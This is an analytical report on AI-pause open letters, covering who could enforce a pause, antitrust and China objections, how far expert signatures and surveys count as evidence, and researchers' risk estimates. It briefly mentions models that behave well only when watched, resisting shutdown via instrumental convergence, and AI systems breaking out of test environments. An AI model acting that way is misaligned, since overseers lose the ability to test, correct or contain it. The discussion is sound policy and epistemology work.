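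Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption so that they can slow down together. Officials were sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chair, saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use both to keep out competitors. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division thought existing law already left room for cooperation on safety. That may be true for sharing information about security flaws, but is much less clear for a joint slowdown.

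A single government can impose penalties, which labs cannot. It can also bind companies that don't want to cooperate, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that this is why Amodei considers regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method. A law would largely remove the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. It would also make trust easier, because a lab would only have to judge whether the government will enforce the law, instead of making four separate guesses about its rivals.

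The American government has already shown that it can act quickly. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But a pause on training is harder to verify than a delayed release, because training takes place inside private data centres. A government that wants to pause training needs inspectors with access to those data centres, and penalties for companies that don't comply. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators with bank supervisors on the grounds that banks take supervisors seriously because the government can punish them.

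The government can regulate AI only within its borders, and doing so may cause harm there. The American Conservative argues that strict rules would crush new companies, which can't afford to comply as easily as Anthropic can.

**Several governments** could cover nearly all frontier development. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. But like the labs, governments have no authority above them to fine those that cheat, so they would have to rely on sanctions or threats to resume development. They also need the most demanding verification. Felstead reports that Anthropic wants labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check that the others have stopped. According to Mowshowitz, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that others can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly if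 its operator reports enough information. An inspector might use this to check whether chips did the work that their owner declared. The parties would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

**Staff** can refuse to do the work, resign or put pressure on their managers. One reader of Mowshowitz's post on the July 2026 letter recalled that OpenAI employees had helped bring back Sam Altman after the board removed him, and thought employee letters like theirs worked because they were aimed at the company's own leadership. Staff can also change how a company uses the time a slowdown provides. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation estimated that only about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers worked on the alignment and control projects he considered critical, and believed this would change only if enough researchers demanded it. Staff can't bind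 another company, and Mowshowitz expects their influence to shrink, presumably because automated research will need fewer of them. But they can see what their own lab is doing without inspectors, and as whistleblowers they could supply some of the verification that everyone else lacks.

The public has the least direct power. Voters can support politicians who promise penalties, and customers can leave a company that behaves recklessly. But customers can also leave a company that pauses and falls behind. The public can't see training runs, so it depends on what companies disclose, voluntarily or by law. When Jason Wolfe of OpenAI signed the July letter, he wrote that democratic decisions are impossible without such information.

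### "They could just stop"

The Next Web quoted an objection to the July letter from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." He is right that they have that power. Several signatories run frontier labs or lead research at them, and none needs the government's permission to cancel a training run.

The best reply is that stopping alone would get the signatories the worst score in either game and might not make anyone safer. A less careful rival would take the lead, and the careful lab would lose the money and influence it needs to improve matters. On this view, the signatories are asking for a change in their competitors' behavior, which they can't bring about themselves.

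But this reply depends on the scores. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the letter, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%. If the danger is that great, the score when both labs continue may be far lower than 1. If it is below 0, a lab would do better to pause even if it were certain its rival would not. Irving believes this point has come and nobody at a frontier lab should now be doing research to make models more capable. Mowshowitz doesn't go that far, though he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

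A lab can avoid this conclusion by claiming that a rival would handle the technology worse. Each lab may believe this of the others, as Felstead notes, but they can't all be the most careful. The claim also doesn't excuse a lab from taking steps that require little sacrifice. A lab with a clear lead can slow down somewhat without losing it, and any lab can let evaluators in. Karpf adds that Amodei's concern did not lead him to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. That is a fair reason not to leave the decision with him, though it doesn't show that he is insincere.

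### "Why would China wait?"

The economist Christian Catalini raised the other standing objection to the July letter: "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" Senator Mike Rounds had already rejected the 2023 pause letter on similar grounds, seeing a greater risk in pausing while competitors leapt ahead. The Diplomat's *China Isn't Losing Sleep Over ChatGPT* (2023) replied that Beijing had little interest in leading in language models. That reply is much weaker now that Chinese developers produce models only months behind the best American ones.

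A better reply is that China would slow down without choosing to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6–7 months behind and would be 13–14 months behind if it could not follow American work. Chinese labs train models on the outputs of American ones, adopt methods American labs have already proved, and learn from published research and sometimes from spying. They are also short of chips. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American computing power for AI at roughly 16 times China's. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy, so they would gain less from continuing alone than Catalini's question suggests. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

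The evidence for this is still thin. The newsletter mtslive made a similar argument in *America First* and called it speculation. The type of restriction also matters. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to shrink the United States' lead, while holding back finished models would probably preserve it. But a company that holds back its models can keep making them more capable, so the policy that best protects the lead does the least about what might go wrong inside the labs.

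The reply also fails for a long pause, because Chinese labs would still make progress on their own. A lead of a few months can't support a halt of several years, let alone an indefinite prohibition. Amodei accepts this limit. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough and got no clear answer, and in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* he doubts that any lead would feel large enough. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, estimated the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". His figures are close to ChinaTalk's, but he used them to argue against slowing down.

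Protecting the lead may also make an agreement less likely. Amodei wants both, but Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Campaigners who want a prohibition need to persuade Beijing as well as Washington, but if ChinaTalk's estimates are right, those who want a slowdown of some months can reasonably ask Washington alone.

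Catalini's objection is weakest against demands that barely slow anyone down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that safety tests for a large model cost about $25 million, compared with $25–75 billion for training it. That is at most a thousandth of the training cost, too little to decide a race. The estimate supports testing, but it does not show that a pause would have so little effect on the race.

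### The cost of delay

Both games assume that a joint pause is better for everyone than a joint race. Some opponents of a halt deny this. If a joint pause scored 0.5 instead of 3, there would be no coordination problem, and inspectors and penalties would only enforce the worse result. To these opponents, it doesn't matter who is asked to halt, because they think nobody should.

The main drawback of a halt is that it would delay AI's benefits. Amodei, who wants to slow down, makes this point as strongly as any opponent. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A halt could also hurt the finances of many people who have never used a frontier model, because roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios.

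Supporters of a slowdown reply that delay postpones the benefits, while a catastrophe would end them. Ball, for instance, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. The reply is strong if the delay is short and the danger is large. But people who die during the delay never get the benefits, and a temporary restriction can outlast its purpose. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter promised to fight "a bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates".

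A pause is justified if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than what the delay loses. That depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether anyone can use the time to make it less likely. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal failed on the second point because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He now thinks current models have made the time valuable. People who consider a catastrophe very unlikely can accept his view of the research and still think a pause would lose more than it prevents.

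The possibility that a pause is a mistake also affects who should be asked to act. If one lab pauses needlessly, its rivals can still develop the medicines it might have helped to discover, but a needless pause that governments impose on every lab would stop all of them from doing so.

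## When a list of expert names is a reason to believe a warning

Whether a pause is needed depends on how real the danger is, and most people who read an open letter can't judge that for themselves. They can't inspect a frontier model, and few could follow the research on what one might do, so they mostly have to decide whether to believe the people who signed.

### The argument in five premises

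Anyone who cites a letter's signatories as a reason to halt AI development relies on roughly this argument:

1. Experts say that advanced AI poses a real danger of catastrophe.
2. These experts are reliable on this question.
3. The danger is too great to accept.
4. A halt would reduce the danger at a tolerable cost.
5. The addressee should bring the halt about.

A list of signatures directly supports only the claim that some experts see a danger, and readers can check that without knowing anything about AI. Finding out what share of all experts agree requires a survey.

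Whether the experts are right depends most on their technical knowledge. Someone who trains neural networks can help judge whether today's methods reliably give a model the goals its makers intended, or whether a lab's tests would detect a model that behaves well only when watched. But the chance of a catastrophe also depends on how fast AI improves and on what companies and armies do with it. Predicting these means forecasting what people and institutions will do, and training neural networks gives little practice at that.

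How much danger is too much is a question of values. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson writes in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) that scientists have no special expertise on the value judgments that enter their work. The views of the clergy and actors who signed the 2025 superintelligence statement therefore count as much as a computer scientist's on whether the risk is worth taking, though their signatures are no evidence that AI is dangerous.

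Whether a halt would work depends mostly on economics and politics, and whether its downsides are acceptable depends partly on values. Who should be asked to act depends on the law and on who can make rivals comply.

People can therefore accept the warning and still reject the halt, as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did in 2023. Even a sympathetic reader should be less sure of the conclusion than of any one premise. For example, a reader who accepts that experts see a danger and is 80% sure of each of the other four premises, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% sure that all five are true.

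### What a layperson can check

A layperson who hears experts disagree can try to settle the issue directly or can try to judge the experts, as *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* puts the choice. The direct approach is unpromising, because the experts' training gives them a large advantage on the issue itself. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, therefore asked what a layperson could find out about the experts. He listed five kinds of evidence:

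- the arguments that each expert gives and how they answer their rivals;
- how many other experts agree;
- appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, including degrees and other credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

The shortest open letters contain no arguments, so readers have to look for them elsewhere. Goldman thinks a public debate can help even a listener who can't follow the evidence. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the listener has some reason to think the first knows more. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide to expertise, since debaters can practise them.

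Anderson similarly asks whether people respond to objections or just repeat themselves. She also distrusts anyone who takes an idea to the press or politicians before making the case to other experts. Open letters are aimed at the press and politicians, so a reader applying her test should check whether the signatories have also defended the warning in research papers that their critics could answer.

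Credentials are easy to check, and the organisers of open letters display them prominently. Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's Turing Awards are excellent evidence that they understand neural networks, but much weaker evidence that they can forecast what governments and companies will do with the technology.

Anderson, though, thinks a layperson should mainly ask whether trustworthy experts have reached a consensus. She would look for it in reviews of the research literature, surveys with representative samples and reports by bodies such as national academies. She does not include open letters, and one of her examples, the Oregon Petition, shows why. By 2008 the petition, whose organisers deny that people are dangerously warming the planet, had 31,072 signatures, almost as many as the AI pause letter. Only about 1,400 of the signatories claimed a doctorate in a subject related to climate.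 *Scientific American* randomly sampled 30 signatories who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher. Six of the 30 said they would no longer sign.

The pause letter has much better names at the top than the Oregon Petition. Comparing the two shows that either side of a scientific question can collect about 31,000 signatures, not that the letter's warning is wrong. A survey that Anderson cites found that 97% of climatologists who were actively publishing on climate change thought human activity contributed significantly to warming.

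### When five warnings count as one

More warnings should carry more weight if the experts reached their views separately. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9, and each expert would issue a warning with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.3 if it isn't. These made-up numbers make the experts modestly reliable, since they are twice as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it isn't.

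Under Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the odds that the danger is real by how many times likelier the evidence is if it is real than if it isn't. One expert's warning is twice as likely if the danger is real, so it raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%. If five experts decide independently, the probability that all five warn is 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%, if the danger is real and 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, if it isn't. Five warnings are therefore 32 times as likely if the danger is real, and they raise the odds to 32:9, a probability of about 78%.

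Now suppose that one expert decides and the other four sign whatever that person signs. All five will warn with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.3 if it isn't, as if there were only one expert. The probability that the danger is real rises to about 18%, and would stay there if 400 more people followed the same leader.

Goldman made this argument about a guru with slavish followers, and he also gave a general condition. A second expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Someone who follows a colleague 80% of the time, whether the colleague is right or wrong, adds no weight despite not being a perfect copy.

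Most signatories are probably somewhere between followers and independent judges. Suppose the leading expert gives a warning and the four colleagues each weigh the reasons for it separately. Each then signs 90% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it isn't. Each colleague's signature multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 1.5, and all five signatures together raise the probability to about 53%.

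Some philosophers think Goldman went too far. In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that dependent opinions are generally worthless. He argues that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that a person can rely on a colleague without copying blindly. If a student copies a classmate's answer in a logic exam after checking it, or after checking that the classmate is usually right, an onlooker has a little more reason to trust the answer. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt describe two experts who separately read the same new book and accept its conclusion. Because both used their own knowledge to judge the book, hearing from both is better than hearing from one.

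Zach Barnett defends the older view in *Belief Dependence* by defining dependence more carefully. On his account, a second expert's opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the first expert's answer and how the experts worked could have predicted the second answer with certainty. A student who really checks a copied answer might reject it, so the student's agreement is not certain in advance and has some value.

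Barnett's definition also covers people who have never met. He imagines millions of people who judge the sex of chickens by the same method. The method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies it. If they all say a chicken is male, the chance that it is male is 90%, the same as if only one had said so.

Signatories of AI letters might likewise all rely on one argument, such as the claim that a very capable system would resist being switched off. If that argument has a flaw none of them can see, they are all wrong. Unlike Barnett's chicken-sexers, researchers can misapply an argument, so each careful reader who accepts it adds some support, but much less than a researcher who reached the same conclusion from a different experiment.

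Barnett's reply largely settles the dispute over blind followers. The arithmetic is sound for anybody who would have signed regardless of the facts, but Lackey's careful copyists would not have done so. In practice, it matters how many signatories resemble these copyists, and the letters provide little evidence of that. Some people who signed the pause letter had studied the subject for years, but others may have seen Bengio's name and trusted him.

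### The missing denominator

The five warnings in the example also came from a group of exactly five, whereas readers of an open letter usually can't tell how many people declined to sign it.

Suppose there are 100,000 AI researchers and 1% of them would sign a warning whatever the facts, perhaps because they are pessimists or because a friend asked them. If nobody else would sign, the organisers will collect 1,000 names whether or not the danger is real. A reader who thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was real should still think so after seeing the list, even if it is full of professors.

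A list of 1,000 names could even be evidence against the danger. If 1% of a field of 100,000 people would sign when there is no danger and 3% would sign when there is, a real danger should produce about 3,000 names. A reader who knows these numbers and sees only 1,000 names should become less worried.

The same effect appears in the smaller example. If ten independent experts considered the question and five declined to warn, the refusals offset most of the evidence from the five warnings, and the probability that the danger is real is about 18% instead of 78%. If 20 experts considered it and 15 declined, the probability falls below 0.1%, because about 12 of the 20 should have warned if the danger were real.

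This calculation counts every missing signature as a refusal, which is unfair to the organisers of real letters. Many researchers who didn't sign never saw the text, never sign open letters, or agreed with the warning but disliked the demand.

When the group is very small, readers can work out for themselves how many experts could have signed. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement, and LeCun did not. With the same made-up probabilities, two warnings and one refusal raise the probability from 10% to about 20%. That increase is much smaller than the one suggested by a list with two laureates at the top and no mention of the third. Even this figure depends on their judgments being more independent than they probably are, because the three know each other's work well.

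A list of experts who endorse a warning can refute a sweeping claim, even if it doesn't show what share of all experts agree with the warning. For example, the first two names on the 2023 statement are enough to refute the claim that no serious computer scientist worries about extinction.

### Experts on something that has not happened

Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people and can answer new questions about it correctly. By that definition, nobody can yet say who the experts on AI catastrophe are, because nobody knows whose beliefs are true. In a weaker sense that he also allows, an expert knows the existing evidence and what leading researchers make of it. Bengio and LeCun are both experts in that sense, although they can't both be right about the risk of catastrophe.

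Goldman suggests that track records may be a layperson's best evidence of expertise. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only astronomers can predict it now, but anyone in the city that day can see whether they were right. After enough correct predictions, people who know no astronomy can tell that astronomers have expertise.

Waiting to see whether a prediction comes true doesn't work for human extinction, since nobody would be left to check. Each year of survival is only weak evidence against the warning, because most people who give it are worried about systems that don't exist yet. Smaller predictions are more useful. Researchers who said years ago that AI systems would break out of restricted test environments deserve some credit now that this has happened. The credit is limited, because breaking into another company's computers is very far from killing everyone.

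The lack of feedback should reduce a reader's confidence in every expert on the question, whichever side they take. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance. He also argues that experts have much the same cognitive biases as everyone else. If experts' judgments about AI catastrophe are no better than chance, they would be as likely to warn of an imaginary danger as of a real one, and no number of independent signatures would move the reader from 10%. Mizrahi's conclusion is hard to accept for eclipses or car repairs, where mistakes soon become obvious, but it is much more plausible for an event that has never happened.

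Anderson sorts people into eight levels of expertise on any scientific question, from laypeople to leaders of the field who have won its major prizes. Her ranking works well for climate change because climatologists study the future of the climate. Most AI researchers try to make particular systems work better rather than study the future of AI, and they may know little about how a whole industry or an army will use those systems.

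AI safety researchers study the danger directly, but many of them chose the field because they were already worried, so their agreement was predictable and is weaker evidence than one would expect from their numbers. Leaving them out would still be a mistake, because they have read the evidence most closely. Professional forecasters have measurable track records, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years.

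None of these groups can answer the whole question, so it is better to ask each about the part it knows. AI researchers can say whether anyone has a reliable method of controlling a system more capable than its makers. A virologist can say how much a model would help someone who wanted to build a biological weapon. A forecaster may be the best judge of how soon any of this will matter.

Agreement between groups with different knowledge is also worth more than agreement within one group. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, argues that ten identical experts who decide separately have only checked the same evidence ten times, while experts with different skills can find different mistakes. Wright also shows that independence alone does not guarantee more reliable agreement. Finnur Dellsén's proof that agreement is more reliable among experts who think for themselves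 assumes that independent and dependent groups are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. If they are instead equally likely to agree on it when it is false, agreement is more reliable among the dependent experts.

Anderson advises suspending judgment on subjects without a consensus. But someone who suspends judgment about a danger can still take precautions, just as people buy fire insurance without believing that their house will burn down. Suppose a halt would remove a tenth of the danger. If the danger is 78% likely, the halt is worthwhile as long as a catastrophe would be at least 13 times as bad as the halt itself. If it is 18% likely, the catastrophe has to be about 55 times as bad. People who think extinction would be thousands of times worse than a delay would favour the halt in both cases, so for them the number of expert names hardly matters. The weakness in their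 reasoning is that, with stakes that high, even a very small probability would justify a halt, so they need some evidence that the probability is more than a guess.

### Hype and moats

Critics of the letters often say AI companies have selfish reasons to warn about AI. One charge is that the warnings are hype, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful and therefore valuable. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies AI's present harms, objected that the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies" were promoting the danger of AI acting on its own. Andrew Ferguson's remark about "moat-digging" refers to the other charge, regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

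Someone's stake in a conclusion is a legitimate reason to trust them less. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knew only who had paid for a study would be right to take that into account, even though the gap doesn't prove that the companies' researchers were biased. Companies may mostly pay for studies of drugs that already look promising.

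The drug studies seem to support taking AI companies' warnings seriously, because a company that says its own drug is dangerous is speaking against its interest. Critics who call the AI warnings hype argue that AI is different because the warning helps sell the product. This is plausible for a vague warning about the distant future, but less so for one that leads customers or governments to delay a purchase or restrict a release.

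Discounting company leaders' signatures also weakens the warning less than critics sometimes suggest. If two of the five independent experts in the earlier example would have warned whatever the facts, their signatures provide no evidence, but the other three still raise the probability from 10% to 47%. Signatories who stand to gain from the warning may also be telling the truth. To dismiss the warning altogether, critics would need to show that most of the other signatories have a similar interest or followed those who do.

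That is difficult for the 2023 extinction statement, whose signatories included more than 100 professors of AI. Some may consult for companies or own shares, which reporters could check in university disclosures and company filings. Professors can also have an interest in research funding. Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to outsiders to improve its chances of funding, and AI safety researchers benefit when people take the danger seriously.

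Employees who ask for a way to slow their own companies down seem to be speaking against their interest, because many own shares that could lose value in a slowdown. But they risk little by asking if they don't expect the government to act, and they would lose nothing if a slowdown protected their employer from newer rivals. An employee who resigned over the danger and gave up unvested shares would be more convincing.

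The accusation of hype does not fit the pause letter well, because the companies with the most to sell did not support it. But some signatories stood to gain in another way. Emad Mostaque's Stability AI had no model at the level of GPT-4, so a ban on training anything more powerful would have stopped the leaders and left his company free to catch up.

People who dismiss the danger may also have interests. An executive who wants to sell AI without new regulation gains if the public believes it is safe, and LeCun worked for Meta when he declined to sign the extinction statement. Goldman observes that experts on both sides of a dispute often have compromising interests. When they do, comparing those interests gives the reader little help in deciding which experts to believe.

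Warnings motivated by hype or regulatory capture would leave different evidence from sincere ones. If company leaders warn in order to promote their products, we would expect them to prefer statements that require nothing of them, such as the extinction statement. We would also expect their private messages to be calmer than their public remarks. Courts sometimes force companies to hand over such messages, and the consumers' lawsuit of September 2026 might produce some. People who were exaggerating for their employer would also have less reason to continue after leaving and selling their shares.

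If the companies want to shut out rivals, the evidence should be in the rules they propose. A licence that costs every developer the same would hurt a small company far more than OpenAI, while a limit on the largest training runs would mainly restrict the leaders. The request for an antitrust exemption fits the charge of regulatory capture, because it would let established companies agree on how fast to develop AI. Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators before its rivals counts somewhat against that charge, though evaluators cost a company much less than a cancelled training run would.

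## What signatories and other AI researchers say when asked

### Why people signed the pause letter

In the spring of 2023, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023, *Why They're Worried*). They wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly all the early ones with links to MIT, 143 people in total. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 of the signatories.

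Almost none of these people signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a British research firm, didn't believe any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University in Texas, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought it made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Others liked the idea of a pause. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be wise to give everybody "a chance to breathe a bit".

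A large majority of the interviewees did not share the letter's apocalyptic concerns. Most mentioned job losses. Many also worried about misinformation, fraud and the growing power of a few companies, and some about the treatment of the low-paid workers who label data for AI systems. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was one of the few who worried most about extinction. He argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

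They all agreed that AI development was moving too fast, and none wanted to leave it entirely to the free market, but they disagreed about the remedy. Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work. Vardi objected to nearly all of the letter, but he was one of three people who raised the possibility of regulating advanced AI as strictly as nuclear and biological weapons. That would restrict developers far more than a six-month pause, so his objections did not mean he opposed restraint.

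Most of the interviewees had signed to get attention, and Struckman and Kupiec identified three audiences they hoped to reach: developers, regulators and the public. Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious and believed they had slowed down, though he admitted it was impossible to know. Other signatories wanted to reach regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. Joe Kwon, who studies how to make AI models behave predictably in new situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew public attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed.

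A signature on the pause letter is therefore weak evidence that the signatory expected a pause or feared extinction, and better evidence that they thought AI companies were moving too fast. Anyone who counts every signature as a warning of catastrophe will overestimate how many experts gave that warning.

The paper has serious limits. Struckman and Kupiec wrote it for a university course, without peer review, and described their sample as exceptionally small and biased. About three-quarters of the people they contacted did not contribute, and signatories with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. The interviewees also approved how the paper represented them, which makes misquotation unlikely but gave them a chance to soften what they had said. The interviews show that some prominent people signed a text they largely disagreed with, but 37 replies can't establish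 how common this was among tens of thousands of signatories.

False signatures on the letter are easier to deal with than half-hearted ones, because the people named can deny having signed and the organisers can delete their names. An identity check would not have removed Vardi's name, since he did sign, and a reader of the list couldn't tell his signature from that of someone who agreed with every word.

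### Who answers surveys of the field

Surveys can reach researchers who never signed anything. They also start from a known number of invitations, which open letters lack.

The longest-running survey series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round and lists the earlier ones, which had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The latest answers date from December 2024 but were not published until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the project emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 10% replied. Researchers at frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less and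 less there.

Other surveys are much smaller. In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues emailed 8,000 people who had published papers at three leading machine learning conferences, offering a $50 gift card for ten minutes' work. Only 120 of them, or 1.5%, agreed to take part (*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, 2024). Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about 10% (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). Most of those Field invited had written papers for NeurIPS, one of the same conferences, and the rest included doctoral students and AI safety researchers.

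Low response rates distort the results if worried researchers are more or less likely than others to reply. Grace and her colleagues looked for signs of this in the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and reported in the journal version that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but researchers with the same job and background can still hold different views about AI, and the more worried ones may be more likely to reply.

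Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the researchers surveyed in 2023 with the audience at a Harvard University event, who answered an adapted version of one of the same questions. The researchers put the chance of a disaster for humanity at 16.2% on average, while the audience put it at 50.5% before the event started. The slightly different wording and two years of AI progress between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but people who choose to attend such an event are also unlikely to be typical.

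### How likely they think a catastrophe is

In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The median estimate was 5%.

That figure is now out of date, since Portfolio reports that the median rose to 10% in December 2024. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

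The wording of a question can greatly affect opinions about something as unprecedented as this. The same survey asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer was 2042. When it asked about automating every occupation instead, the answer was 2098. The 56-year gap is hard to explain, since machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job, and AI Impacts couldn't fully explain it either. If researchers' forecasts vary this much with the wording, their estimates of extinction risk could also be far too high or far too low.

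In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked about smaller catastrophes over a shorter period. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Anonymity makes the experts less likely to defer to a famous colleague, but their final answers are not independent, because they have all read the same arguments. In late 2025, 272 people took part in three rounds covering 24 kinds of risk, giving estimates for those they knew about. For 18 of the 24, their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was 10% or more, assuming that companies and governments took no additional precautions.

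In that study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A cyberattack that shut down banks for several weeks might qualify without killing anyone, so the figures are of little use for estimating the risk of extinction. Saeri and colleagues also cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%. That is lower than AI Impacts' median of 10%, but AI Impacts' question had no deadline and also counted disempowerment.

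### Whether the worried researchers know more

The least concerned people in Field's survey were the least familiar with research on AI safety. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as not being switched off. Field also asked about *scalable oversight*, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of the people who knew this term well or fairly well agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those who knew it less well.

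Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Another possible explanation is that people who are already worried go on to study safety. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, who know the research well and are unusually worried, and they could account for much of the pattern. The correlations are also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence explains only about 5% of the variation in whether people think catastrophic risks are overstated.

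Field also ran a small experiment that counts somewhat against the unfamiliarity explanation. Respondents rated their beliefs before and after reading one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the passages had any effect. If researchers were relaxed mainly because they had never encountered the arguments, reading one should have changed some minds. But the passages took less than five minutes to read, and people seldom change their view of their own field that quickly.

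The most concerned respondents, for their part, knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning methods, so each side could accuse the other of not knowing the relevant research.

Even so, the two camps overlapped more than their public arguments suggest. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate these risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. That is a reasonable position, since an engineer can think the public exaggerates the risk of a bridge collapsing and still want other engineers to inspect it.

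### Which dangers come first

Researchers can consider a catastrophe fairly likely and still worry more about something else. When Saeri and colleagues asked the Delphi participants to choose the three risks that concerned them most, they most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of participants), the concentration of power (23.5%), and disinformation (22.1%). If the participants had spread their choices evenly over the 24 risks, 12.5% would have chosen each one. About twice that share chose weapons and cyberattacks, but nearly three-quarters of the experts left that risk out of their top three.

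Respondents to the December 2024 survey were also more worried about misuse than about machines with bad goals. Portfolio reports that 83% thought AI's role in spreading false information, such as faked videos, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was around 70% for dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, and 46% for a very powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. The other 97% did not necessarily dismiss it, since people can take a risk seriously without it being their main concern.

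The pause letter warns about propaganda and lost jobs, which makes it closer to these priorities than the extinction statement. This may help explain why it attracted people like Vardi, who thought that "we must deal with the clear and present danger" and that doomsday was not upon us.

### Who they think should act

In October 2023, about half a year after the pause letter appealed first to the labs, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts who should manage most of the risk from advanced AI. About 15% chose the companies that develop it. More than half preferred an international option that combined treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations, so the result doesn't show how many would have supported a treaty by itself.

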